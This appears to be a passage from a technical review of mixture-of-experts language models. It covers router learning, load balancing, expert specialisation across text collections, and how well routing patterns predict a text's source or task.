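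Proposition 2 describes how a balancing penalty acts on this. Wang and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a simpler one, the squared distance between the batch's average gating output and a perfectly even one. For small logits the softmax is nearly linear:

*p*ᵢ ≈ 1/*E* + (*g*ᵢ − average logit)/*E*

Averaging over the batch cancels the deviations ξ, and what remains is

penalty ≈ (1/*E*²) × sum over experts of (*o*ᵢ − average offset)².

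This is zero only if all the offsets are equal. In that case the shared direction raises every logit by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax, so μ does not affect which experts run.

The result assumes logits near zero, deviations that average out, and a router trained only for balance. Real routers also learn from next-token prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect training to shrink the effect of shared directions but not eliminate it.

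They looked for this in released models by measuring how strongly the rows of the selected experts respond to the strongest shared directions. The router of gpt-oss-20b, which they list as trained with a balancing penalty, suppresses those directions. The router of Trinity Mini, trained without one, does not. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained with the penalty, and Moonlight, trained without it, differed in the same way.

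The comparison is seriously confounded, because both models without the penalty were trained with Muon, a newer training algorithm, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained with the more common AdamW. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small models that differed only in the algorithm and found that Muon can itself create a shared direction. At the first expert layer of the smaller model, the hidden states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW. The busiest expert there received four to seven times its fair share early in training. Subtracting the batch average from the router's input removed the overload and changed the prediction error by less than 0.003 over the first 3,000 steps. So the shared component caused the imbalance, and the router did not need it. Testing whether a penalty teaches large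 models to suppress it would require a comparison in which only the penalty varies.

Balancing can make a text's source visible in the list of selected experts, because it removes the preference that all sources share. Suppose a layer has two experts and selects one per token. Every token's logits favour expert 1 by 0.6, physics papers add 0.2 to that lead, and novels subtract 0.2. Expert 1 then leads by 0.8 for physics and 0.4 for novels, so it processes every token and its selection doesn't reveal the source. Once balancing removes the common 0.6, the leads are +0.2 and −0.2, so physics tokens go to expert 1 and tokens from novels go to expert 2.

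That works only if batches mix sources. In a batch of only physics papers, all tokens share the 0.2 too, so the penalty pushes against the whole 0.8, and in a batch of only novels it pushes against the whole 0.4. Only a router that routes physics and novels the same way satisfies the penalty in both batches. Wang and colleagues suggest that their proposition may explain why specialisation collapses when the training data are less diverse, for example with small batches.

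### How a row of the router comes to match its expert

Both propositions take the router's weights as given or treat balancing in isolation. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, worked out how next-token prediction shapes the router and the experts together. By the chain rule, the gradient of the prediction error *L* for expert *i*'s row *w*ᵢ is a number times the hidden state:

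∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = γᵢ *h*

Each neuron in the expert also starts by taking the dot product of its own input weights *u* with the same hidden state, so its gradient has the same form, ∂*L*/∂*u* = δ *h*. γᵢ and δ differ because they carry different error signals, but both updates are multiples of *h*. A token that the layer sends only to other experts changes neither the row nor these weights. After many steps, the row and the expert's input weights each equal their random starting values plus a weighted sum of the hidden states that the expert has processed.

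Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling, and it could explain how a small early preference grows. An expert that happens to receive many LaTeX commands builds their hidden states into its weights and its row, so the next LaTeX command may score higher and activate the expert's neurons more strongly. But these hidden states carry no labels, so LaTeX from a textbook and LaTeX from a forum post affect the expert in much the same way if the model represents them alike.

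The derivation holds exactly for plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each coordinate of an update separately, which changes its direction, so the shared history makes alignment likely but does not guarantee it. Where a balancing penalty adjusts unselected rows, those rows also include contributions from tokens that their experts never processed.

To test the idea, Ahrac and colleagues fed 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and recorded each selected expert's router score and how strongly its neurons initially responded. In all three models, experts with higher scores tended to respond more strongly. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. OLMoE's selected experts responded more strongly in every layer on both measures, but in each of the other two models, one of the two measures showed almost no average difference.

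They also removed, one layer at a time, the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router row, without changing which experts were selected. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this hurt prediction 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median of 32 control directions did. The row's direction was the most damaging one in only one layer. The direction therefore matters to the expert's computation, but other directions usually matter too.

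Their most telling experiment removes the learned routing weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in angle to its own hidden state, with a small bias to even out the load. In a model of about a billion parameters, this gave a training perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.40, against 15.01 for the same model with a learned router. A router therefore seems to learn mostly to group similar hidden states. The remaining gap was largest for rare words and tokens on the border between groups. The researchers compared the two routers at only one model size and did not examine whether the groups correspond to sources.

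Ahrac and colleagues used the same set-up to compare balancing methods in two models that started from identical weights. One model used the bias method, and the other used a balancing penalty and a second penalty on large logits. The cosine similarity between different rows of the router, averaged within a layer, was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in three layers of the model with the penalties, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the model with the bias method. They conclude that the penalty erodes the differences between experts.

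The cosines alone don't support that inference. If all 64 rows contain the same extra component, it adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. The rows can therefore look alike and still route as sharply as they would without it. Proposition 2 predicts something of this kind, since it requires the rows' responses to the shared direction to be equal but not necessarily zero. Subtracting the average row before comparing what remains would be a fairer measure.

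### When training provably finds clusters

Coupling explains how a preference can persist, but not that training will find a sensible division of the data in the first place. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, proved that it does so for one kind of artificial data. Each input consists of several vectors, called patches, and has a label *y* of +1 or −1. The data fall into *K* clusters, and cluster *k* has two vectors of its own, a label vector *v*ₖ and a centre vector *c*ₖ, all perpendicular to one another. An input from cluster *k* contains, in random order:

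- the label vector *v*ₖ, multiplied by the label and by a random strength;
- the centre vector *c*ₖ, which marks the cluster;
- the label vector of some other cluster, with a random sign, as a distraction;
- patches of random noise.

Chen and colleagues first show that a single network that processes the patches separately and adds up the results can't exceed 87.5% accuracy when the true and distracting vectors are equally strong on average. An input from cluster 1 or 2 with the patches *v*₁ and −*v*₂ has the label +1 if it contains the centre *c*₁ and −1 if it contains *c*₂. With the patches −*v*₁ and *v*₂, the labels are reversed. Let the network's outputs be *s* for the first pair of patches, *t* for the second, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the centres. To get all four cases right, *s* + *m*₁ and *t* + *m*₂ must be positive, while *s* + *m*₂ and *t* + *m*₁ must be negative. Both pairs add up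 to *s* + *t* + *m*₁ + *m*₂, which can't be positive and negative at once, so the network gets at least one case in four wrong. Such conflicting inputs make up half the data, so the error is at least one eighth.

A mixture of experts avoids this problem because the router can use the centre vector. The main theorem covers a layer that selects one expert per input, where the experts are small non-linear networks and there are somewhat more experts than clusters. With enough training examples, gradient descent from random starting weights almost surely reaches near-zero error on new data. The experts form *K* groups, each accurate on one cluster, and the router sends almost every input to an expert from the group for its cluster.

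In the proof, training has two stages. At first the router's weights are near zero, so it distributes inputs almost at random, and each expert drifts towards the cluster whose label vector best matches its initial weights. The router learns which expert suits which centre vector only after this. The experts' random initial weights therefore determine which expert gets which cluster.

Simulations with four clusters and eight experts support this. A mixture of non-linear experts reached 99.5% accuracy, against 79.5% for a single non-linear network. The researchers also measured how mixed each expert's inputs were, on a scale from 0 (one cluster per expert) to about 1.39 (all four equally). The value was 0.10 with non-linear experts and 1.30 with linear experts, although linear experts could in principle solve the task. On real images, a mixture was no better than a single network at the standard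 ten-class CIFAR-10 task. With a ResNet18 network, it gained about four percentage points on a version where the task is to tell whether a picture has been rotated. In that version, the kinds of object form clusters unrelated to the answer.

Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the argument from yes-or-no labels to predicting a number. Inputs in each cluster scatter around that cluster's own centre. The target is the sum of a function specific to the cluster and a function common to all clusters. The common function is multiplied by a weight for each cluster, and these weights add up to zero, so the clusters' training signals for it cancel out in a single network. They prove that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters, while a mixture of experts recovers them. The proof assumes that the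 experts and the router are trained in separate phases, with the experts reset in between, whereas in language models everything is trained at once. Ahrac and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Dikkala and colleagues of how routers and experts come to correspond, which again assumes clustered data.

These theorems show that experts can specialise without anyone assigning them roles. They leave open whether the same happens in language models, because they assume data built from clusters, each with a clean marker for the router and its own prediction rule. Physics papers and novels largely share the same rules of English grammar, and separate experts may offer no benefit for a token like "the". Chen and colleagues leave transformers and natural language to future work.

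### What the theory predicts for sources

If routing follows the hidden state, the router can receive only the information about a text's source that the hidden state carries at that layer, in directions that affect the routing scores. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) isolates these directions in each layer as a "router-control subspace". *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that grouping tokens by this part of the hidden state gives groups with a more uniform meaning than grouping them by the whole hidden state, so these directions may well be useful for identifying a text's source. However, tokens with similar meanings can come from different sources, as the example of the closing bracket showed.

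A text's source should also affect routing differently at different depths. Early hidden states mostly reflect the token itself, so early routing can reveal a source mainly through its vocabulary. Later hidden states contain more context, and Wang and colleagues found that in deep layers the same token went to different experts in different contexts. They suspect that the last layers represent the model's upcoming output more than its input, which would fit their finding that unrelated prompts can share nearly all their experts there.

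A fairly simple experiment could test the theory that routing follows the model's internal representation of a text. It would compare the hidden states and routing of texts from two sources, matched for vocabulary, layer by layer. If the theory is right, the routing should separate the sources only in layers where the hidden states also separate them.

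## Expert usage compared across text collections

The most direct way to look for domain experts is to run texts from several collections through a model and count how often each expert processes tokens from each one. In the two best-known counts, Mixtral's experts handle about the same share of every collection, whereas some of OLMoE's experts handle far more of one collection than of another. Newer counts disagree as well. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between the models, which developers trained in different ways. The rest arises because researchers use different baselines, broader or narrower categories of text, and different layers and positions in the text.

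### Mixtral, OLMoE and the effect of training

To test whether Mixtral's experts had specialised in fields such as mathematics, biology or philosophy, Jiang and colleagues counted expert selections on parts of The Pile in the first layer (0), a middle layer (15) and the last layer (31). In all three, each of the eight experts' share of selections was very similar for arXiv papers, PubMed abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated exercises, for which the shares differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to its artificial text, which covers little of ordinary language.

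The comparison relied on bar charts, which would show a strong specialist but could hide small, steady differences between sources. The same study found that neighbouring tokens are not routed independently, which weakens any evidence about a source. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the collection, against 12.5% by chance.

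Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also found no clear specialisation by data source in OpenMoE, an early family of open models that they built. The token itself mostly determined which expert processed it.

Muennighoff and colleagues found the opposite in OLMoE. One expert in its first layer processed nearly every token of arXiv text, compared with 12.5% if tokens were spread evenly. Many other experts were also used far more or far less than the even level on arXiv and GitHub. Use was much closer to even on C4, a broad collection of web pages. They ran the same count on Mixtral and again found its experts near the even level for every collection, so the difference between the models does not come from the counting method.

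Mixtral's lack of specialists may come from the way Mistral made the model. Mistral reportedly used sparse upcycling, in which developers take a trained dense model, copy its feed-forward network once for each expert, add a new router and continue training, but it has published little about this. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested this explanation, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also think it likely. Identical copies start with no advantage on any kind of text, whereas in the proof by Chen and colleagues, random differences between the experts' starting weights decide which cluster each expert takes. The copies can still become different, because the new router sends them different tokens. The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in the number and size of their experts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of upcycling.

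The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two methods of balancing load across experts. DeepSeek trained two 16-billion-parameter models, one with a balancing penalty and one with the bias method, then measured each expert's load on parts of The Pile relative to an even load. In the model with the bias method, expert load varied more between collections. DeepSeek's explanation is that the penalty applied to each training sequence separately, so it pushed the tokens of every document towards an even spread over the experts. The bias method balances only the batch as a whole, so a code file can use a few experts heavily as long as other texts use the rest.

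Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick report that Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty computed on small slices of a batch produced a model with the same pattern of expert use for every topic. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp* that a small batch mixes too few kinds of text. OLMoE's training batches held about four million tokens, enough to mix many sources, but the effect depends on how many tokens the penalty covers at once. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

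### Busy experts and specialised experts

An expert's token count is evidence of specialisation only when compared with a baseline. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) compare each expert's share of tokens with the share it would have if all experts were used equally. In DeepSeekMoE, the model they studied, the router selects 6 of 64 experts for each token, so that share is about 9.4%. They call an expert specialised in a collection if it processes significantly more of that collection's tokens than this. On English books, French reading-comprehension questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few experts were far above the baseline and most processed few tokens.

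An expert that is busy everywhere passes this test for every collection, so passing it does not show a preference for French or mathematics.

Lasy and colleagues use a baseline that corrects for this. For each expert and each subset of The Pile, they compute

preference ratio = p(subset | expert) / p(subset)

The numerator is the fraction of the expert's tokens that come from the subset, and the denominator is the subset's fraction of all tokens. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals p(expert | subset) / p(expert), the expert's share of the subset's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means that the expert receives the subset's tokens at the same rate as other tokens, regardless of how many tokens it receives overall.

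The two baselines can give opposite verdicts on the same expert. Suppose a layer selects 8 of 64 experts, so even use is 12.5%, and a corpus has equal amounts of arXiv papers, code and novels:

| | Share of arXiv, code and novel tokens | Compared with even use | Preference ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40%, 40%, 40% | Far above for all three | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Expert B | 2%, 6%, 1% | Below for all three | 0.67, 2.0, 0.33 |
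| Expert C | 30%, 10%, 5% | Above for arXiv only | 2.0, 0.67, 0.33 |

Expert A looks specialised in every text collection by the first standard, which compares its use with even use across experts, but in none by the second. Expert B's use is skewed towards code as strongly as expert C's is towards arXiv, but this skew doesn't show up in a comparison with even use.

Lasy and colleagues computed the ratio for gpt-oss-20b in an early, a middle and a late layer (4, 12 and 20). They used about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of The Pile, including scientific papers, legal text, code and web pages. The ratios clustered tightly around 1 in all three layers. If different experts handled different subsets, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be many times larger than 1. Some experts did have high ratios for particular subsets, such as GitHub or arXiv.

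The clustering shows that specialists are rare in this model but does not rule them out. With 32 experts and 16 subsets, each layer has 512 ratios, so one specialist per subset would account for only 16 of them, about 3%. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets are a rough stand-in for domains, and that experts might divide text in ways that cut across domains, such as by syntax. In their main experiments, experts responded to collections of unrelated narrow features, which supports this view.

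A source can also be easy to identify when the ratios are close to 1, because small differences in expert usage add up over a long text and across the model's 768 experts.

### One group of experts for nine subjects

A third method is to list the most-used experts for each domain and count how many the lists share. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. They recorded the gating output at only the last token of each question, averaged these outputs over each domain, and compared the domains' top-*k* experts, where *k* is the number of experts the model selects per token.

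Overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78. Averaged over layers and pairs of domains, the similarity was 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically shared more than seven of their eight top experts in OLMoE and Qwen3. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average. The lowest similarity was 0.80 in OLMoE, 0.71 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.53 in Qwen3.

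Wang, Xu and colleagues then looked for a stable core of experts, which they call a "standing committee". They select the experts that rank in the top *k* in more than 80% of domains, then keep each one that no other beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. The resulting committees have one to five members and hold up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The researchers conclude that a small shared group dominates the computation and that specialisation is much less common than people believe.

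These shares are less striking than they sound. In this study, only 12% to 20% of OLMoE's experts counted as used, close to the 12.5% that the router selects for a single token, so the weights seem to cover little more than the selected experts. If a layer selects six experts with equal weights, any four of them hold 66.7% of the total weight. The last column below applies this calculation to the middle and deep layers that the paper highlights.

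| Model and layer | Experts selected | Group size | Group's share of the weight | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 8 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 6 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 6 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 8 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 8 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

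Most of each group's share therefore comes from the router repeatedly selecting the same experts. This repetition is the important finding, and it depends on the study's choice to examine the last token. MMLU prompts commonly end with "Answer:", after which the model has to produce a letter. If these prompts did too, the study compared the routing of the same token in nine settings, and the overlap is weak evidence of how the model processes the physics or law earlier in the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that these inputs are short, at fewer than 100 tokens. They suggest that the shared experts reflect whatever the hidden states have in common, perhaps the syntax of the test questions.

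In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a shared group of experts appears with both MMLU and C4 text, but most of its members differ. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 C4 web pages in ten languages, sorted into four groups of languages. They again found compact groups of one to four experts, holding between 12% and 66% of the weight, and took this as confirmation. However, across the 14 layers in the C4 results, the groups have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them also belong to the MMLU group in the same layer.

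Membership is also sensitive to the cut-off *k*. When Wang, Xu and colleagues varied it for OLMoE, only 17% of the original members remained at *k* = 4, 39% at *k* = 6, and fewer than 30% at *k* = 12 or 16.

Their procedure also yields some evidence that subjects can be distinguished by their routing even when their top experts are nearly the same, and so hardly specialised. Before looking for a shared group of experts, they tested whether each domain's gating outputs formed a cluster, and kept only the domains whose clusters were compact and separate enough from the others. The differences between these domains must then lie in the exact weights or in the few experts they do not share.

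Comparisons between models also depend on the measure. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark that combines eleven measures of specialisation, cooperation and isolation among experts, ranks Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models among the most specialised and DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the most evenly spread over subjects. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the same average Jaccard similarity on MMLU, 0.87, and only Qwen3's lower minimum suggested stronger divisions. The two DeepSeek models also differ greatly in size and training, so a ranking of one does not transfer to the other.

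### Languages, subjects and depth

Expert use differs most clearly between languages, and the differences depend heavily on the layer. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used FLORES-200, which contains the same passages translated into many languages. They ran the passages in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. Because the passages match in content, any difference in routing comes from the language, not the topic.

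For each passage and layer, they averaged the full gating output over all tokens. They then compared each translation's average with that of the English original using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Gating outputs become more concentrated in deeper layers, which by itself affects the divergence, so they corrected for this.

The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in the middle layers, which used much the same experts for every language. Qwen3 showed this pattern most clearly. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layers differed more than the last. Phi-3.5-MoE fitted the pattern only without its first two layers, and its first layer used the same few experts for every language. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed the pattern for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages.

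*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs of English, Chinese and Arabic, with routing most similar in the middle layers.

Routing in the middle layers also reflects how well a model handles a language. Bandarkar and colleagues compared routing with scores on Belebele, a reading test based on the same passages. In OLMoE's middle layers, divergence from English had a correlation of −0.80 to −0.95 with test accuracy, and in gpt-oss-20b the correlation was −0.40 to −0.60. For Bambara, a West African language that all four models handle badly, the divergence stayed high throughout. A difference in routing can therefore mean that the model failed to recognise a text's content, rather than that it has experts for that kind of text.

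Bandarkar and colleagues compared routing for English medical instructions and GSM8K mathematics problems with routing for general English passages. The differences were smaller than those between languages, and were largest in the middle layers instead of the outer ones. A study of only the middle layers would therefore tend to find differences between subjects but miss those between languages, and the reverse would be true of the outer layers. The choice of layers can't explain the result for Mixtral, since Jiang and colleagues included a middle layer and still found almost no difference between subjects.

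Bandarkar and colleagues also searched for individual specialists. They measured the share of tokens on which each expert ran in a language or subject collection, then subtracted its share in the general passages. The difference was near zero for most experts and large and positive for a few. In gpt-oss-20b, only 9 of the 512 experts in layers 4 to 19 passed a threshold of 30 percentage points for mathematics. This is consistent with the tightly clustered preference ratios that Lasy and colleagues found in the same model, where a few experts also had strong preferences and many had weak ones. No expert in any of the four models passed the threshold both for a language and for either mathematics or medicine.

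These experts run more often on mathematics than on general text, but this comparison does not show what else they do. Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often runs on Spanish may have many other roles, and that Spanish may be a small part of what it processes in a broader mix of text. The mathematics collection consists of questions with worked answers, whereas the general passages are ordinary prose, so some of the 9 experts may respond to the format.

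In the last layers, tokens in the same non-English language consistently went to the same few experts, while English tokens spread over many. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to load balancing during training on mostly English data. Balancing the load requires spreading English tokens over most of the experts, but tokens from a language that makes up a small part of the data can go mostly to a few experts without disturbing the balance.

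By the same reasoning, if each expert processes exactly 12.5% of the training tokens, a category that makes up more than 12.5% of the data can't send all its tokens to one expert, however different it is from other text. This fits the OLMoE counts, where narrow collections such as arXiv had strong specialists and general web text did not. Merging many subjects into "science", or many websites into "web text", also makes specialisation look weaker, because differences in how the parts are routed average out.

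### Prompts and generated text

Nearly all of these counts come from text given to the model as input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also examined routing while a model generates text, and found three limits on what such counts can establish.

They began with solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament and recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed them. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all expert selections, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of these experts, and solutions by one model to two different problems overlapped about as much. Two solutions by the same model to the same problem overlapped far more, in every layer.

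Subject alone therefore predicts expert use poorly at this fine scale, since routing differs even among texts that are all competition mathematics. A solution's author affects routing about as much as the problem does. This weakens the case that experts specialise in particular mathematical topics, but it is encouraging for identifying sources, because the model that wrote a text is a kind of source.

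In the second experiment, the instruction-tuned model Ling-mini received pairs of related requests. Some pairs asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style. Others asked for one concept in plain and in mathematical language, or for solutions to competition problems in different languages. The two requests in each pair activated nearly the same experts during the prompt. During the response, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and expert usage during the prompt did not predict which. Expert usage counted only on questions, such as those in MMLU, may therefore not reflect usage in the answers.

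The third limit is that two very different texts can activate almost the same experts at almost the same rates in the deeper layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this when they gave gpt-oss-20b a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, and a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon. Expert usage for the two texts diverged as the model worked on its answer to the question.

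To see how common this was, the researchers kept only the 12 of 32 experts in the last layers that were used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Doing this in the last one or two layers raised the prediction error by less than 10% for prompts on four different topics. The increase was much larger on text that included the model's responses, so the experts that the prompts hardly used were important for writing responses.

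This fits the earlier suspicion that the last layers represent the model's upcoming output. Replies from gpt-oss-20b begin with the same fixed markers and often with similar phrases, so different prompts would look alike in those layers. In support of this, removing the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, reduced the convergence. ERNIE-4.5-21B, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning stage, also did not show the convergence as strongly.

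Expert usage can also converge without chat formatting. When an input was repeated up to 12 times, models that had routed domains differently moved towards using the same experts for all of them. Repetition strengthened the component that the hidden states had in common, so even texts about unrelated subjects ended up with similar expert counts. Chat formatting and repetition can thus hide differences between sources that the same model shows on plain documents.

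## Predicting the source of a text from its routing

Usage counts show whether bodies of text differ on average. A prediction test is stricter, because a classifier must predict the category of a single new text from its routing. These tests mostly succeed, whether the classifier receives only the selected experts or the full gating output. However, few of them predict a text's source, and few researchers have checked whether simple word counts would predict the category equally well.

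### Task signatures in OLMoE

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, ran 80 prompts through an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE. The prompts were 20 programming tasks, 20 mathematics problems, 20 requests for stories and 20 factual questions. For each prompt, Avinash counted how often each layer selected each of its 64 experts, then divided by the layer's total number of selections. Over 16 layers, this gives a routing profile of 1,024 numbers, which does not include the experts' gating values.

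To compare two prompts, Avinash took the cosine similarity of their profiles in each layer and averaged over the layers. Prompts from the same category had an average similarity of 0.84, and prompts from different categories 0.62. A simulated router that picked experts at random gave a value between the two, so load balancing alone does not explain the pattern. The gap between the categories was smallest in the early layers and largest near layer 13.

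Avinash then trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the profiles and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each prompt was tested once. It classified 74 of the 80 prompts correctly (92.5%), while guessing would give 25%. With only 80 prompts, the true accuracy on prompts of this kind could plausibly be between 85% and 97%.

*Directional Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a network whose router adjusts internal directions instead of selecting experts. Matching each text to the nearest average profile correctly sorted 23 of 24 texts into mathematics, code, prose and factual writing. With so few texts, the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

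Avinash tested one model on one small set of prompts, and the categories are tasks rather than sources. A request for a story and a factual question could come from the same website.

Avinash's profiles also include the routing of the 32 tokens that the model wrote in reply to each prompt. For a 16-token prompt, the reply would supply two thirds of the profile. A reply to a programming task soon contains code, so the classifier may partly recognise what the model wrote. This could also contribute to the strong signal in the deeper layers, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that late layers represent the model's upcoming output. Avinash's records mark each token as prompt or reply, so repeating the test on the prompts alone would be easy.

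### How vocabulary alone can separate sources

The largest gap in the OLMoE test is the lack of a word-count baseline. Routing depends on the words in a text, so a routing profile contains their frequencies in altered form, even though, as Avinash stresses, the classifier never receives the words.

Suppose an expert runs on 80% of tokens that are digits or mathematical symbols and on 10% of all other tokens, whatever the source. If such symbols make up 20% of the tokens in mathematical web pages, the expert processes 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of the tokens in those pages. If they make up 2% of the tokens in novels, it processes about 11% of the tokens there. The expert is about twice as active on the mathematical pages, although its rates for symbols and for other tokens are the same in both sources.

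In general, let P(*v* | A) be the share of source A's tokens that are of type *v*, and let *q*ᵢ(*v*, A) be how often expert *i* runs on that type in texts from A. The expert's frequency in source A is then

*f*ᵢ(A) = sum, over token types *v*, of P(*v* | A) × *q*ᵢ(*v*, A).

The difference between two sources splits exactly into two parts:

*f*ᵢ(A) − *f*ᵢ(B) = sum of [P(*v* | A) − P(*v* | B)] × *q̄*ᵢ(*v*) + sum of P̄(*v*) × [*q*ᵢ(*v*, A) − *q*ᵢ(*v*, B)]

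The bars denote averages of the two sources' values. The first sum is the effect of vocabulary, and the second is the effect of routing the same token differently in the two sources. If only one source uses a token type, that type's whole contribution counts as vocabulary. In the example of digits and symbols, the second sum is zero.

Vocabulary is evidence about a text's source, and someone who only wants to identify the source has no reason to discard it. But if a classifier relies on the first sum, we can learn no more about the router from it than from a word count.

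The second sum is not always zero. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The first layer selected mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Routing similarly depended on context when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical setting. In OpenMoE, by contrast, Xue, Zheng and colleagues found that the token itself mostly determined the routing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe this is because OpenMoE had not been trained enough. One word and one sentence are slim evidence, but they suggest that predictions from deeper layers can draw on more than vocabulary.

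Word counts are often enough to sort texts like Avinash's. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes a system that chooses among several complete language models, which it calls experts. The system first sorts each query into one of four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, programming, common sense and general knowledge. It does this with logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give less weight to words common to many texts. Requests for a Python function or a story are likely to contain the word "function" or "story", so a similar classifier might match the 92.5% that Avinash got from routing.

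### How many of the words survive in the selected experts

Nuriyev and Kulp measured how much information about the words remains in the routing. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b in passages of 32 tokens. For each token, they recorded which four experts each of the 24 layers selected, but not their order or scores. They then trained networks to recover the tokens from these records.

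A small network that processed each token's routing record separately identified the exact token 63.1% of the time, out of 201,088 possibilities. A transformer that processed the records of all 32 tokens together identified 91.2% of tokens when tested on 10 million tokens it had not trained on. The transformer can use what it has learned about English, so the expert selections for one word help it identify the next.

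Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. For a decoder that is wrong a fraction *e* of the time and chooses among *V* tokens, the average uncertainty left about a token is at most

−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) + *e* log₂(*V* − 1) bits.

With *e* = 0.088 this comes to 0.43 + 1.55, or about 2 bits, compared with 17.6 bits if all tokens were equally likely and nothing was known. Real tokens are far from equally likely, so not all of the difference has to come from the routing.

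Anyone with such a decoder could reconstruct approximate text from the routing and run a word-count classifier on it. For text of this kind, the selected experts from all layers therefore contain most of the information about the source that the words do. Accurate source prediction is to be expected even if no expert is devoted to any source, because weak preferences add up over a text. A logistic regression trained on 80 prompts could not learn anything like the full decoding, but it can predict the source if a word like "function" shifts a few routing frequencies.

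The decoder results come from one model and one collection of web pages. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test records from fewer layers, so the results do not show how much of the vocabulary a single layer retains.

### A comparison with word counts

Another test does include a vocabulary baseline, but it predicts a passage's role in an argument, not its source. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 then labelled each of the 78,955 sentences or clauses in the solutions as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

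The researchers trained linear probes on the router logits of all 128 experts, after subtracting each token's mean logit. The softmax removes this mean anyway, so the probes had exactly the information in the full gating output. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and false labels, and weights all six categories equally. Always choosing the most common label scores 0.096.

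For a single token, the router logits scored 0.608 at their best layer, and the hidden state scored 0.658 at its best layer. The logits of nine neighbouring layers together scored 0.659, although they are about half the size of one hidden state. This agrees with the data-processing inequality, under which one layer's logits cannot contain more information about the source than the hidden state they are computed from, but the logits of several layers together can match it.

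Routing scored 0.709 on whole segments. The model's input embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has processed it, scored 0.624, and TF-IDF scored 0.566. Routing still scored 0.677 without the first five tokens of each segment, compared with 0.693 for the same segments in full, so its advantage did not come from opening words such as "Wait".

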